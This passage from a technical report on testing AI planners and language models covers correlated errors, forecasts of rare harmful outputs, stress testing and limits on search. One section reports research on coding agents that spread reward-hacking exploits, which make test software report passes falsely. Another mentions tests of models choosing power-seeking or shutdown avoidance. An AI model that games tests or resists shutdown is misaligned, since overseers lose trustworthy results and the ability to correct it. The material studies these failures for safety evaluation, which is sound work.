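Suppose the results of n attempts each have variance v, and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ. Their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, compared with v/n if the attempts were independent. The n attempts are therefore worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ however large n gets.

For two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, Bay and Yearick estimated ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same problem, at 0.41 to 0.61. At those values, 10,000 attempts at one problem measure average accuracy about as well as two attempts at different problems. With ρ = 0.4, a tester who runs 1,000 copies on each of 100 problems makes 100,000 attempts but learns about as much as from 250 independent ones. This correlation can arise without the copies influencing one another. In another dataset, nearly all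 of it came from some problems being harder than others, and a model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next.

Voting among copies has a related limit. When a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition problems, at least one answer was right for 88 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45 percent. The accuracy of the most common answer barely changed after 64 attempts. If the most common answer to a problem is wrong, adding copies makes the vote more likely to return it.

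Shared errors also do more harm in use. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck on any day. If their errors are independent, about ten get stuck each day, and more than 30 almost never get stuck on the same day. If they all misjudge the same kind of ice, which covers the city one day in a hundred, all 1,000 get stuck on that day and none do on the other 99. The average is still ten a day, but an operator with a crew for 30 robots can't handle the icy day. Robots running the same model also make poor backups for one another. However, a developer who finds the error can fix it in every copy with a single update.

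Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. In an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, reported in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote of five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have given. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that two models can agree often just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline. Whatever explains the agreement, a backup that fails on the same hard problems is of little use.

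### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

OpenAI's replay method, described in the previous section, can measure only misbehavior that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages. A large deployment can produce much rarer failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, describes a way to forecast them from a test in which nothing went wrong.

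A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same query. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that an answer to it shows the behavior in question, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably look safe in a test with one answer per query, and so would one with a probability of 1 in a billion. Measuring the probabilities reveals which is closer to failing. Jones and colleagues use them to define three measures of risk:

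| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one bad answer when each of n queries gets one answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

To forecast these, they turn each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores nearly follow a straight line,

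ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for n queries is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert this score back into a probability.

For example, suppose a test has 900 queries. According to the fitted line, one query in 90 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 900 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which give a = −5.68 and b = −19.41. For 90,000 queries, ln n is 11.41, so

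ψ = −(11.41 − 19.41) / (−5.68) = −1.41,

and p = exp(−exp(1.41)), or about 1.7 percent. In this example, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 90 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 900 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 9,000 | 10^(−2.67), or 0.2% |
| 90,000 | 10^(−1.78), or 1.7% |

If the other queries follow the same line, the chance of at least one bad answer in 90,000 queries is roughly 10 percent, although no single query is likely to produce one. The rule of three, applied to 900 clean answers, would allow up to about 300 bad answers in 90,000. The forecast can be much more precise because it uses how close each query came to failing, but it depends on the line continuing beyond the test.

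### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four Claude models, mostly by calculating the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

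Across all the test and deployment sizes, 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For behavior frequency, the average error was a factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries, it was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

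They also tested whether instructions to act as, for example, a medical or sales assistant could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose harmful actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability of a harmful choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than the harmless one.

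The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when either assumption fails. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

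### Later tests and extensions

In one test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input that the test doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15 percent of the grids contain many traps. A test with 96 grids has a 13 percent chance of including at least one of these, but a deployment with 1,920 grids contains about three on average. A line fitted to grids without traps can't be used to predict how the agent handles traps. The delivery robot in the corridor has the same problem if no test route goes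 near the pit.

The proposed remedy is to train the system so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 on the grids and by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. But a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make the system safer. In one version of the password experiment, which had no safeguard against raising risk, training improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

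Measuring the probability that a model will produce a given behavior can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but it answered 74 percent harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. They reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To correct for using a different model, they weighted each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the unsafe version.

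Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues still forecast the worst-case risk well when they used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the rest. This was an easy test, because the group they predicted was only 2.3 times larger than the group they used, and a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both.

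Testers could measure something similar by running the planner many times on each problem with different random seeds and recording how often its plan fails. If the planner always returns the same plan, the failure rate is either 0 or 1 and can't be used to detect near misses. Testers would then need another score, such as how far from the goal the executed plan ends.

### When copies share what they find

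Evidence on agents spreading exploits to one another is still thin. The main study is a laboratory experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They specially trained some agents to write code that made testing software report a pass without solving the problem. They then gave other agents examples of this code from different tasks and measured how often those agents submitted an exploit of their own:

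| Agent receiving the examples | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

When its first attempt failed and it could revise its code, GPT-5.5 also used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases after seeing ten examples. The agents picked up exploits through shared memory and from written plans too. These rates don't measure how often exploits arise in ordinary use, because the original agents had learned about the testing software and then trained against it. Agents that had gone through only one of those two steps spread almost no exploits.

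Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit spreads through a chain of agents. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs contain the exploit, and each new agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees one exploit is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then submits a working exploit, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when it has seen none. The share of exploits among the next group of passing programs is then about

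kxθ / u.

The exploit becomes more common if the ratio kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if the ratio is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10 percent, the ratio is 0.6 on tasks that agents solve honestly 80 percent of the time (u = 0.8), but 2.5 on tasks they solve honestly 20 percent of the time (u = 0.2). Exploits spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to compete with them. In the experiments, exploits spread further among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, even after the original agent had left the chain. The code also gained more persuasive comments justifying the exploit.

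Selection can make this worse. Several of the language models that assigned tasks to agents chose the exploiting agent more often than an otherwise identical honest one. When another agent combined four candidate programs into a final one, exploits often survived if no honest candidate had passed the tests, but almost never if one had. These exploits worked against a testing program rather than a world model, but planners that share a library of plans could face a similar problem. If they add plans based on predicted cost, a false plan would enter the library as a success.

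Asking agents to check their own work lowered the rate of exploits for every model in the experiment, though most models still submitted some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most exploits but also rejected some honest solutions, and most reviewers let more exploits through when they knew the code had passed the tests.

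## Can testers search further than the deployed planner will?

Testers can run a planner differently from the way its users will. A deployed robot has to act within seconds, from its current situation, toward the goal it was given. A tester can let one search run all night, choose the starting situation, reset the simulator after a crash, use the world model's gradients, and look directly for wrong predictions, whether or not any task would lead to them. If these advantages are large enough, a small team could find the errors that a million deployed robots would run into, and it would hardly matter that the planner searches further after release.

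### More time for each decision

A tester without a deadline can raise the search budget. The test then also covers an operator who later raises the budget in the same way. With CEM, a search with more candidates per round does not simply contain the smaller search. Extra rounds are easier to handle because, with the same random numbers, the first 30 rounds of a 60-round search are identical to a 30-round search. A tester who executes the plan after every round, as Tian and colleagues do, therefore tests every budget up to 60 rounds in a single search, but needs 60 executions per problem instead of one.

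Testing only with a large search budget can make a system look better than it is. On PushT, Zhang and Li's large search succeeded about five times as often as their small one, so a developer who tested with the large search and released the small one would greatly overestimate how often the released system succeeds.

### Choosing the starting situation

Choosing where to start each test can save far more work. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested learned agents (not planners) in simulation on keeping a humanoid upright and driving a car without hitting a wall. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes from random starting poses. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training took.

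To find falls faster, they trained a second network to predict from the starting pose whether the agent would fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it fell often. The tester draws many poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats. In the median case, this method found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. In the driving task, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Even counting the time to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

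This works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Rerunning the poses that had caused falls during training is simpler and was often quick too. But for one humanoid agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those poses and still fell from others.

A tester who picks hard situations on purpose will see a failure rate far above the real one. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each failure. If situation x occurs with probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

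(1/n) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 crosses ice. A tester puts ice in half of 1,000 tests, and 50 of those fail while all the others succeed. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 deliveries would have had only about a 10 percent chance of containing any failure.

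With such weights, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the one for finding a single fall, because estimating the rate requires examples of every common kind of failure. Estimating the rate also requires knowing p(x), which testers can get by replaying real requests for existing uses but not for new ones.

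### Stress tests from aviation and driving

Engineers have for years used guided search to test safety-critical systems. In adaptive stress testing, the tester controls the random disturbances in a simulation and searches for a likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the maneuvers pilots made when the system had given them no instruction.

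A search algorithm tried sequences of maneuvers and spent more time on the promising ones. A sequence scored a bonus if it brought two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Otherwise it lost points in proportion to the miss distance. Likelier maneuvers also scored higher, because almost any system fails if a pilot behaves strangely enough. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, while random simulation with comparable computing time found none. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving, where deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the original search algorithm and found them more efficiently.

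Bayesian safety validation also estimates how often failures occur. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far to predict where the system will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests points where the predictions are uncertain, points on the predicted edges of failure regions, and likely situations inside those regions. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to test a neural network that detects runways in camera images. In 999 simulated approaches, the network missed the runway 571 times, where random sampling would have produced about 6 misses. After weighting each approach by how common it is, they estimated a failure rate of 0.58 percent.

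That test varied only two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The final estimate came from a grid of 500 × 500 points on the fitted map. With six inputs, a grid that fine would have about 16 quadrillion points, so larger problems need other sampling methods. Moss and colleagues also stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of approaches.

### Following the gradient

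On 50 PointMaze problems, Agrawal and colleagues compared CEM with a planner that follows the world model's gradients. The gradient planner lowered the predicted cost without a matching drop in the true cost. With CEM, the predicted and true costs were almost the same. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans with CEM on this task, so gradients can expose errors that the deployed planner would rarely reach.

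Some of those errors may never matter if the released system uses CEM, and fixing them takes time. But after Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the world model, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time, which gives developers a reason to switch to it later. A test with CEM alone would be a poor basis for that switch.

Gradients are less useful for finding prediction error itself, because the error depends on what really happens, and most simulators and all real robots provide no gradients for that. The altered training data that Agrawal and colleagues used are an easy substitute, but each recorded outcome belongs to the original action, so the computed error approximates the real error well only for small alterations. An altered latent state may also correspond to no real situation.

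### Searching for wrong predictions

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, search for prediction errors without gradients. In their main experiment, each input is a set of starting positions for the robot, the block and the goal in PushT. Each of the six coordinates can take five values, and excluding arrangements that place objects too close together leaves 12,016 inputs. For each input they test, a fixed policy moves the robot in the simulator, and they compare LeWorldModel's forecast with what happens. They repeat this with eight random seeds and average the four largest errors.

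The BasinLens method starts with three random inputs. A Gaussian process then proposes inputs from anywhere in the collection whose predicted error is high or uncertain, while a local search changes one coordinate at a time in the worst inputs found so far. With 64 inputs per run, BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7 percent of runs, compared with 40.6 percent for the Gaussian process alone and 10.9 percent for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the Gaussian process alone could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Judging from the random runs, only about 22 of the 12,016 inputs have errors above the threshold, and random search would need about 440 inputs to match BasinLens. That is about seven times as many as BasinLens uses, far below the factor of 3,100 for the humanoid.

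The optimizer's curse also affects a search for the worst results, so Shi and colleagues freeze the list of inputs they find and rerun them with new seeds. They also test neighboring inputs, which differ by one grid step in one coordinate. In a smaller collection, inputs selected by guided search had an average error of 1.311 on new seeds, compared with 1.292 for random search and 1.186 for the default start, so guided search gained little over random search. The neighborhood test gave a clearer result. In another collection, the average error around the worst inputs was 1.252, about twice that around inputs with middling scores (0.608) or random ones (0.546), so the large errors extend across regions of similar situations.

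Direct search can also find overly pessimistic predictions, which running the planner tends to miss. On Wall, Shi and colleagues examined 900 arrangements of start, goal and door. In 92 of them, the robot went through the door although DINO-WM predicted it would stay on its original side. The 900 arrangements came from a deliberately selected region, so this result does not estimate how common the error is overall.

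A large prediction error does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. Yu treats the link between the two as needing its own evidence, and Shi and colleagues tested it. They had a planner choose among sampled plans twice, once using the world model's predictions and once using the simulator's outcomes. The loss caused by the model is the difference in progress between the two choices, as a fraction of the whole distance to the goal. It was 0.443 in the situations with the largest prediction errors, 0.471 in those with middling errors and 0.328 in random ones. Each group had only four situations, but the results show no sign that the largest errors caused the largest losses.

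To find bad decisions, testers could search for starts and goals where the deployed planner's chosen plan has the largest gap between predicted and true cost. Each start they try requires a full planner run, and the search covers only what testers thought to vary. For example, varying the six PushT coordinates never produces a block of a new shape.

### What a tenfold margin buys

Suppose a planner normally draws 9,000 candidate plans at random for each decision and always picks a false plan if it draws one. Testers run it on 1,000 problems with ten times that search budget and find no failures. The released system then makes one billion decisions, a million times as many as in the test. How many failures could still occur?

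The answer depends on where the error lies. If any problem can contain a rare false plan, a clean test covers 1,000 × 90,000 = 90 million candidates. By the rule of three, at most about one candidate in 30 million is false. A deployed decision then fails with a probability of up to 0.03 percent, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion decisions. If instead the error lies in a rare situation that misleads the planner at any budget, a deeper search of the same 1,000 situations adds nothing. The table gives the 95 percent upper bounds on failures after release:

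| Clean test | Rare false plans in any problem | Rare situations that mislead any search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, normal budget | 3 million | 3 million |
| 1,000 problems, ten times the budget | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 problems, normal budget | 300,000 | 300,000 |

For the first kind of error, the tenfold margin removes one of the six factors of ten between test and release, but it doesn't narrow the gap for the second kind. Using the same computation on ten times as many problems helps with both, but it requires ten times as many executions. A larger budget per decision is therefore most useful when computation is plentiful and executions are hard to run in large numbers, or when the operator may raise the budget later.

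Guided search could close more of the gap. If it found misleading situations 3,100 times faster than random testing, as with the humanoid, and the tenfold margin multiplied that gain, the combined gain would be 31,000, still about 32 times less than a million. With the factor of seven from PushT, it would be more than 14,000 times less. These estimates are optimistic because the two gains may overlap and guided search may find only some kinds of error faster.

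Software testing shows a similar pattern. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that doubling the number of machines can halve the time needed to find the known bugs, but that finding each additional bug within a day might require doubling the number again. At that rate, ten times as many machines would find about 3 more bugs, and a million times as many would find about 20. If planners behaved the same way, and the release searched a million times further than the original test, testing with a tenfold margin would catch about 3 of the 20 additional errors that the release would reach.

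### The simulator has to be right

A tester can confirm that a prediction is wrong only by comparing it with something more reliable. In the experiments on PushT, Wall and the humanoid, the system had to succeed in the simulator itself, so the simulator was a correct reference by definition. Developers of a physical robot have no such reference. Their simulator is another model, and it may share some of the world model's errors, especially if both were built from the same measurements or assumptions.

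Better search cannot remove shared errors. If the simulator shares a fraction h of the world model's errors, and the search misses a fraction m of the rest, the fraction that survives is

h + (1 − h)m.

If 5 percent of errors are undetectable (h = 5 percent), a search that misses half of the detectable errors leaves 52.5 percent of all errors in place. A search that misses 1 percent of the detectable errors leaves about 6 percent, and a perfect search leaves 5 percent.

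A simulator can also produce failures that rarely happen in real life. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, pilots did not receive the early traffic warnings that ACAS X gives, so sudden maneuvers toward another aircraft were more common than they should have been. In one encounter, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The simulation also left out sensor noise, which is one reason near collisions still occur, so the search could not find failures that depend on it.

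Testing in the real world avoids these problems but is slow. At one episode a minute, the 110,000 random episodes needed for one humanoid fall would take 76 days. The guided search would take about half an hour once the training records had been collected, but every fall it found would involve a real robot hitting the floor. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a sample of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the results. This is sensible but leaves the simulator unchecked in the dangerous situations where engineers rely on it most.

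Testers can get more from a small number of real executions by using many of them on plans where the world model and the simulator disagree, since at least one must be wrong. They also need to execute a random sample of harmless plans on which the two agree, because only real execution can reveal an error they share. Running 300 such plans takes five hours at one a minute. If all 300 turn out as predicted, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that shared errors affect no more than about 1 percent of plans of that kind.

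### When to stop

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* says to test for security flaws "indefinitely", but adds that a business will weigh the cost of further testing against its return. It also suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. This suggests testing a planner with a combination of CEM, gradient search and direct search for prediction errors, rather than running any one of them much longer. Testers can stop using a method once it no longer finds new kinds of failure, but a low chance of finding more with that method is weak evidence of what another would find.

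The conclusion testers can draw from a campaign with no failures depends on how they chose the cases. If they drew problems at random from the expected use, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound can still be too weak to guide a decision. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had never fallen in random tests, so those tests could not rank the 36. Guided testing picked out a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

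A guided search that finds nothing does not by itself give such a bound. Lee and colleagues point out that when the search finds no near collision in an encounter, either none was possible or the search missed it. The extreme-value forecasts for rare behavior don't give the bound either, because they also assume a random sample. A tester therefore needs to run some random problems as well as the guided search.

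Testers can plant errors to measure how well the guided search finds them. They could retrain copies of the world model on data with known faults, such as halved movements or a missing door, and count how many of the faults the search finds. Suppose the testers thought before searching that the real model had a 50 percent chance of containing an error of this kind. If the search finds 90 percent of the planted errors but none in the real model, that chance drops to about 9 percent. If it finds only half of the planted errors, the chance drops to 33 percent. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the figures apply only to the budgets, horizons and situations that the search covered.

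## Can the deployed planner be kept within what was tested?

If testers cannot search as far as the released planner will, developers can instead try to keep the planner within what was tested. They can cap its search, change how it scores and picks plans, make it stop when conditions differ from those in the test, or release it gradually and keep testing.

### Fixed budgets

A developer who tests a planner with 30 CEM iterations can release it with a limit of 30. The limit lowers performance only a little if a larger search would not have worked much better, and on some tasks even a far smaller search does about as well.

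*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such a budget. The developer runs the planner twice on the same episodes, once with the full budget of 9,000 scored sequences and once with a smaller one. An episode is "broken" if only the full budget solves it and "rescued" if only the smaller one does. The smaller budget lowers the success rate by the true rate of broken episodes minus the true rate of rescued ones. The developer accepts the smaller budget once the results make it at least 95 percent probable that this drop is no more than 2 percentage points. The developer starts at 300 sequences, a single CEM iteration, and raises the budget in steps, testing each candidate on at most 100 episodes.

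Comparing the results episode by episode shows the uncertainty better than the success rates alone. In one case, the planner solved 85 of 100 episodes with its full budget and 83 with 300 sequences, a drop just within the tolerance. But with 300 sequences it failed 12 episodes it had solved with the full budget and solved 10 it had failed, so the probability that the true drop was within the tolerance was only 50 percent. With 600 sequences, it solved 92 episodes, losing 6 and gaining 13 relative to the full budget, and the probability rose to 98 percent.

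These are some of the accepted budgets, with success rates on 100 new episodes. Fast-LeWM is a faster version of LeWorldModel, and INTACT adds a network that suggests a starting plan:

| World model | Task | Accepted budget | Success, full budget | Success, accepted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | 7,200 | 82% | 82% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | 4,500 | 85% | 88% |
| Fast-LeWM | PushT | 2,400 | 95% | 89% |
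| LeWorldModel | Cube | 1,200 | 71% | 74% |
| INTACT | Reacher | 300 | 85% | 100% |

Across 16 combinations, the accepted budgets averaged 30 percent of the full budget, and success fell by more than 2 points in only two. But some acceptances were based on weak evidence. In two PushT runs, the method accepted a budget after 20 episodes at a probability of 96 percent. When Li and colleagues added the remaining 80 episodes, the probability dropped to 51 percent in one run and 80 percent in the other. Checking the data more often or trying more budgets increases the chance of accepting a budget by luck.

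The method certifies an average success rate, which does not show that the planner is safe. With INTACT on PushT, planning with 8 iterations and with 30 each solved 96 of 100 episodes, but the two settings chose different first moves in every episode, and each solved two that the other failed. A success rate also treats a robot that knocks somebody over the same as one that stops short of its goal. Testers could count collisions instead, but even if they saw none in 100 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

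A cap also works only while the operator keeps it. Operators will be tempted to raise it for harder tasks, and anyone who runs the software on their own machines can probably change it. Running many capped copies on one problem and using the best-scored plan also gets around the cap, so the cap must limit the total search on each problem, across all copies and retries.

### Reading the actions back

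A developer can also make the planner itself less likely to pick adversarial plans. Tian and colleagues do this with what they call a round-trip check. The world model predicts states from the planned actions. A small second network then takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the other. They penalize the plan if the estimate differs from what the planner proposed.

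On the Wall task, for example, a plan might depend on an effect that its own predicted states don't support. A block of its moves might total 10, while the predicted states show a change that took moves totaling only 5 in the recordings.

The second network estimates only the sum of the five moves in a block, because many different blocks connect the same two states. For example, moving left and then right ends in the same place as moving right and then left. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96 percent of the variation in the sums, but it estimated single moves no better than a constant guess.

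With r as the average squared mismatch over the plan's blocks, the planner minimizes

predicted cost + β · (σ_c / σ_r) · r,

where σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch among the current candidates. Dividing by σ_r and multiplying by σ_c puts both on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch counts. The check doesn't have to recognize a bad plan outright. It only has to penalize the bad plan more than a good one, by a margin larger than the world model's mistaken preference for the bad plan.

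On Wall, this raised CEM's success rate from 39 to 76 percent and lowered its adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. On Cube, success rose from 64 to 79 percent, and with MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall, it rose from 56 to 94 percent. Planning took at most about 3 percent longer. Capping the search helped less. When Tian and colleagues chose the best number of iterations using separate problems, CEM reached 56 percent on Wall and 68 percent on Cube.

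The check makes some planners worse. Success fell from 67 to 52 percent with JEPA-WM on PushT, where CEM rarely lost a problem it had solved, and from 100 to 92 percent with DINO-WM on PointMaze. Developers should therefore measure the adversarial rate first and add the check only if it is high.

The check also doesn't remove the danger of a longer search. When Tian and colleagues doubled the iterations on Wall from 30 to 60, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 percent, the same 11-point loss as without it. With the check, the planner searches for plans that satisfy two networks instead of one, and a longer search may find bad plans that satisfy both.

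Some errors should pass the check. If the world model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall to the robot's right, a plan to drive through the gap contains moves to the right, and the predicted states show the robot moving to the right. The robot would hit the wall, but the check would miss the error because the actions and predictions agree.

### Pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to lower the score of any candidate that the scoring model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on best-of-N selection with a small language model. They trained a second network to reproduce the scoring model's internal features on typical answers. On an unusual answer, this network should make larger errors, so they subtracted its error from the score:

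cautious score = score − λ · (reproduction error).

They generated up to 512 answers per question and trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Questions | Score alone | Cautious score | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
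| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. It was less effective on the other two sets, and on BIG-Bench Hard, selection worked best without the original score. That result mainly suggests that the score was badly misleading on that set, rather than that pessimism succeeded.

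The drawback is that the penalty favors familiar answers. In one example, the scoring model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high because the answer did not follow the required format. The penalty could presumably also lower the ranking of a correct answer in an unusual format, or of a robot's roundabout but workable route.

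A robot's plan can also look familiar and still fail, as most adversarial plans on Cube did. Tian and colleagues tested a more traditional form of pessimism on Wall, penalizing plans on which five predictors disagreed. Success rose to 61 percent, compared with 76 percent for the round-trip check. Predictors trained on the same data can learn the same mistake, and the penalty would miss it because they would agree.

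### Picking a good plan instead of the best one

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, giving candidate i a probability proportional to exp(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its score. This avoids always using the top-scored candidate, which is the one most likely to be overrated. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose the scores are percentiles between 0 and 1, as Khalaf and colleagues assume. With many candidates, the method then picks one near the top about λ times as often as a random draw would. In the earlier example, one candidate in a million is a false plan with a perfect score. A planner with λ = 20 picks such a plan in about 20 decisions out of a million, whether it draws 9,000 candidates or a million. Ordinary best-of-N picks one in 0.9 percent of decisions with 9,000 candidates and in 63 percent with a million. The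 drawback is that with λ = 20, the average chosen plan is at the 95th percentile instead of close to the 100th.

The protection depends on using percentiles, because with raw scores a false plan that scores far above everything else can take nearly all the probability. Repeating the selection also undoes the protection, because each round multiplies the weights again. MPPI weights its candidates softly in every round, but with DINO-WM on Wall it still failed on most of the problems it had previously solved.

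Khalaf and colleagues also describe an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the value of λ or N beyond which true quality starts to fall. It needs a sample of candidates with both predicted and true scores, so it can only find the turning point within the range the sample covers.

On robots, the gains were modest. Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection among 75 candidates with their deliberately faulty simulators:

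| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-N | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-N | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reacts too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm reacts too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each row uses a different softness, chosen after seeing the results, so an operator who had to fix one in advance would probably gain less. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of choosing among candidates.

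A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the design, which comes with a guarantee, while working at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, which is very likely safe if only one is rotten.

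If D(a) is the chance of action a under the base distribution, a quantilizer picks that action with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm of any kind is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This 1/q is the factor k from the earlier discussion of how test results carry over to new conditions. If testers execute n plans drawn from the base distribution and none fails, the quantilizer's failure rate is at most about 3/(nq). For n = 100,000, that limit is 0.03 percent when q is 10 percent and 0.3 percent when q is 1 percent. The bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds however wrong the world model is and however many candidates the planner ranks.

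It does depend on a good base distribution. CEM's first round of near-random moves would be a poor one. If only one such plan in 10,000 gets the robot through the door, q has to be about 1 in 10,000 for the robot to succeed, and the bound after 100,000 clean plans is 30 percent. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions should come from.

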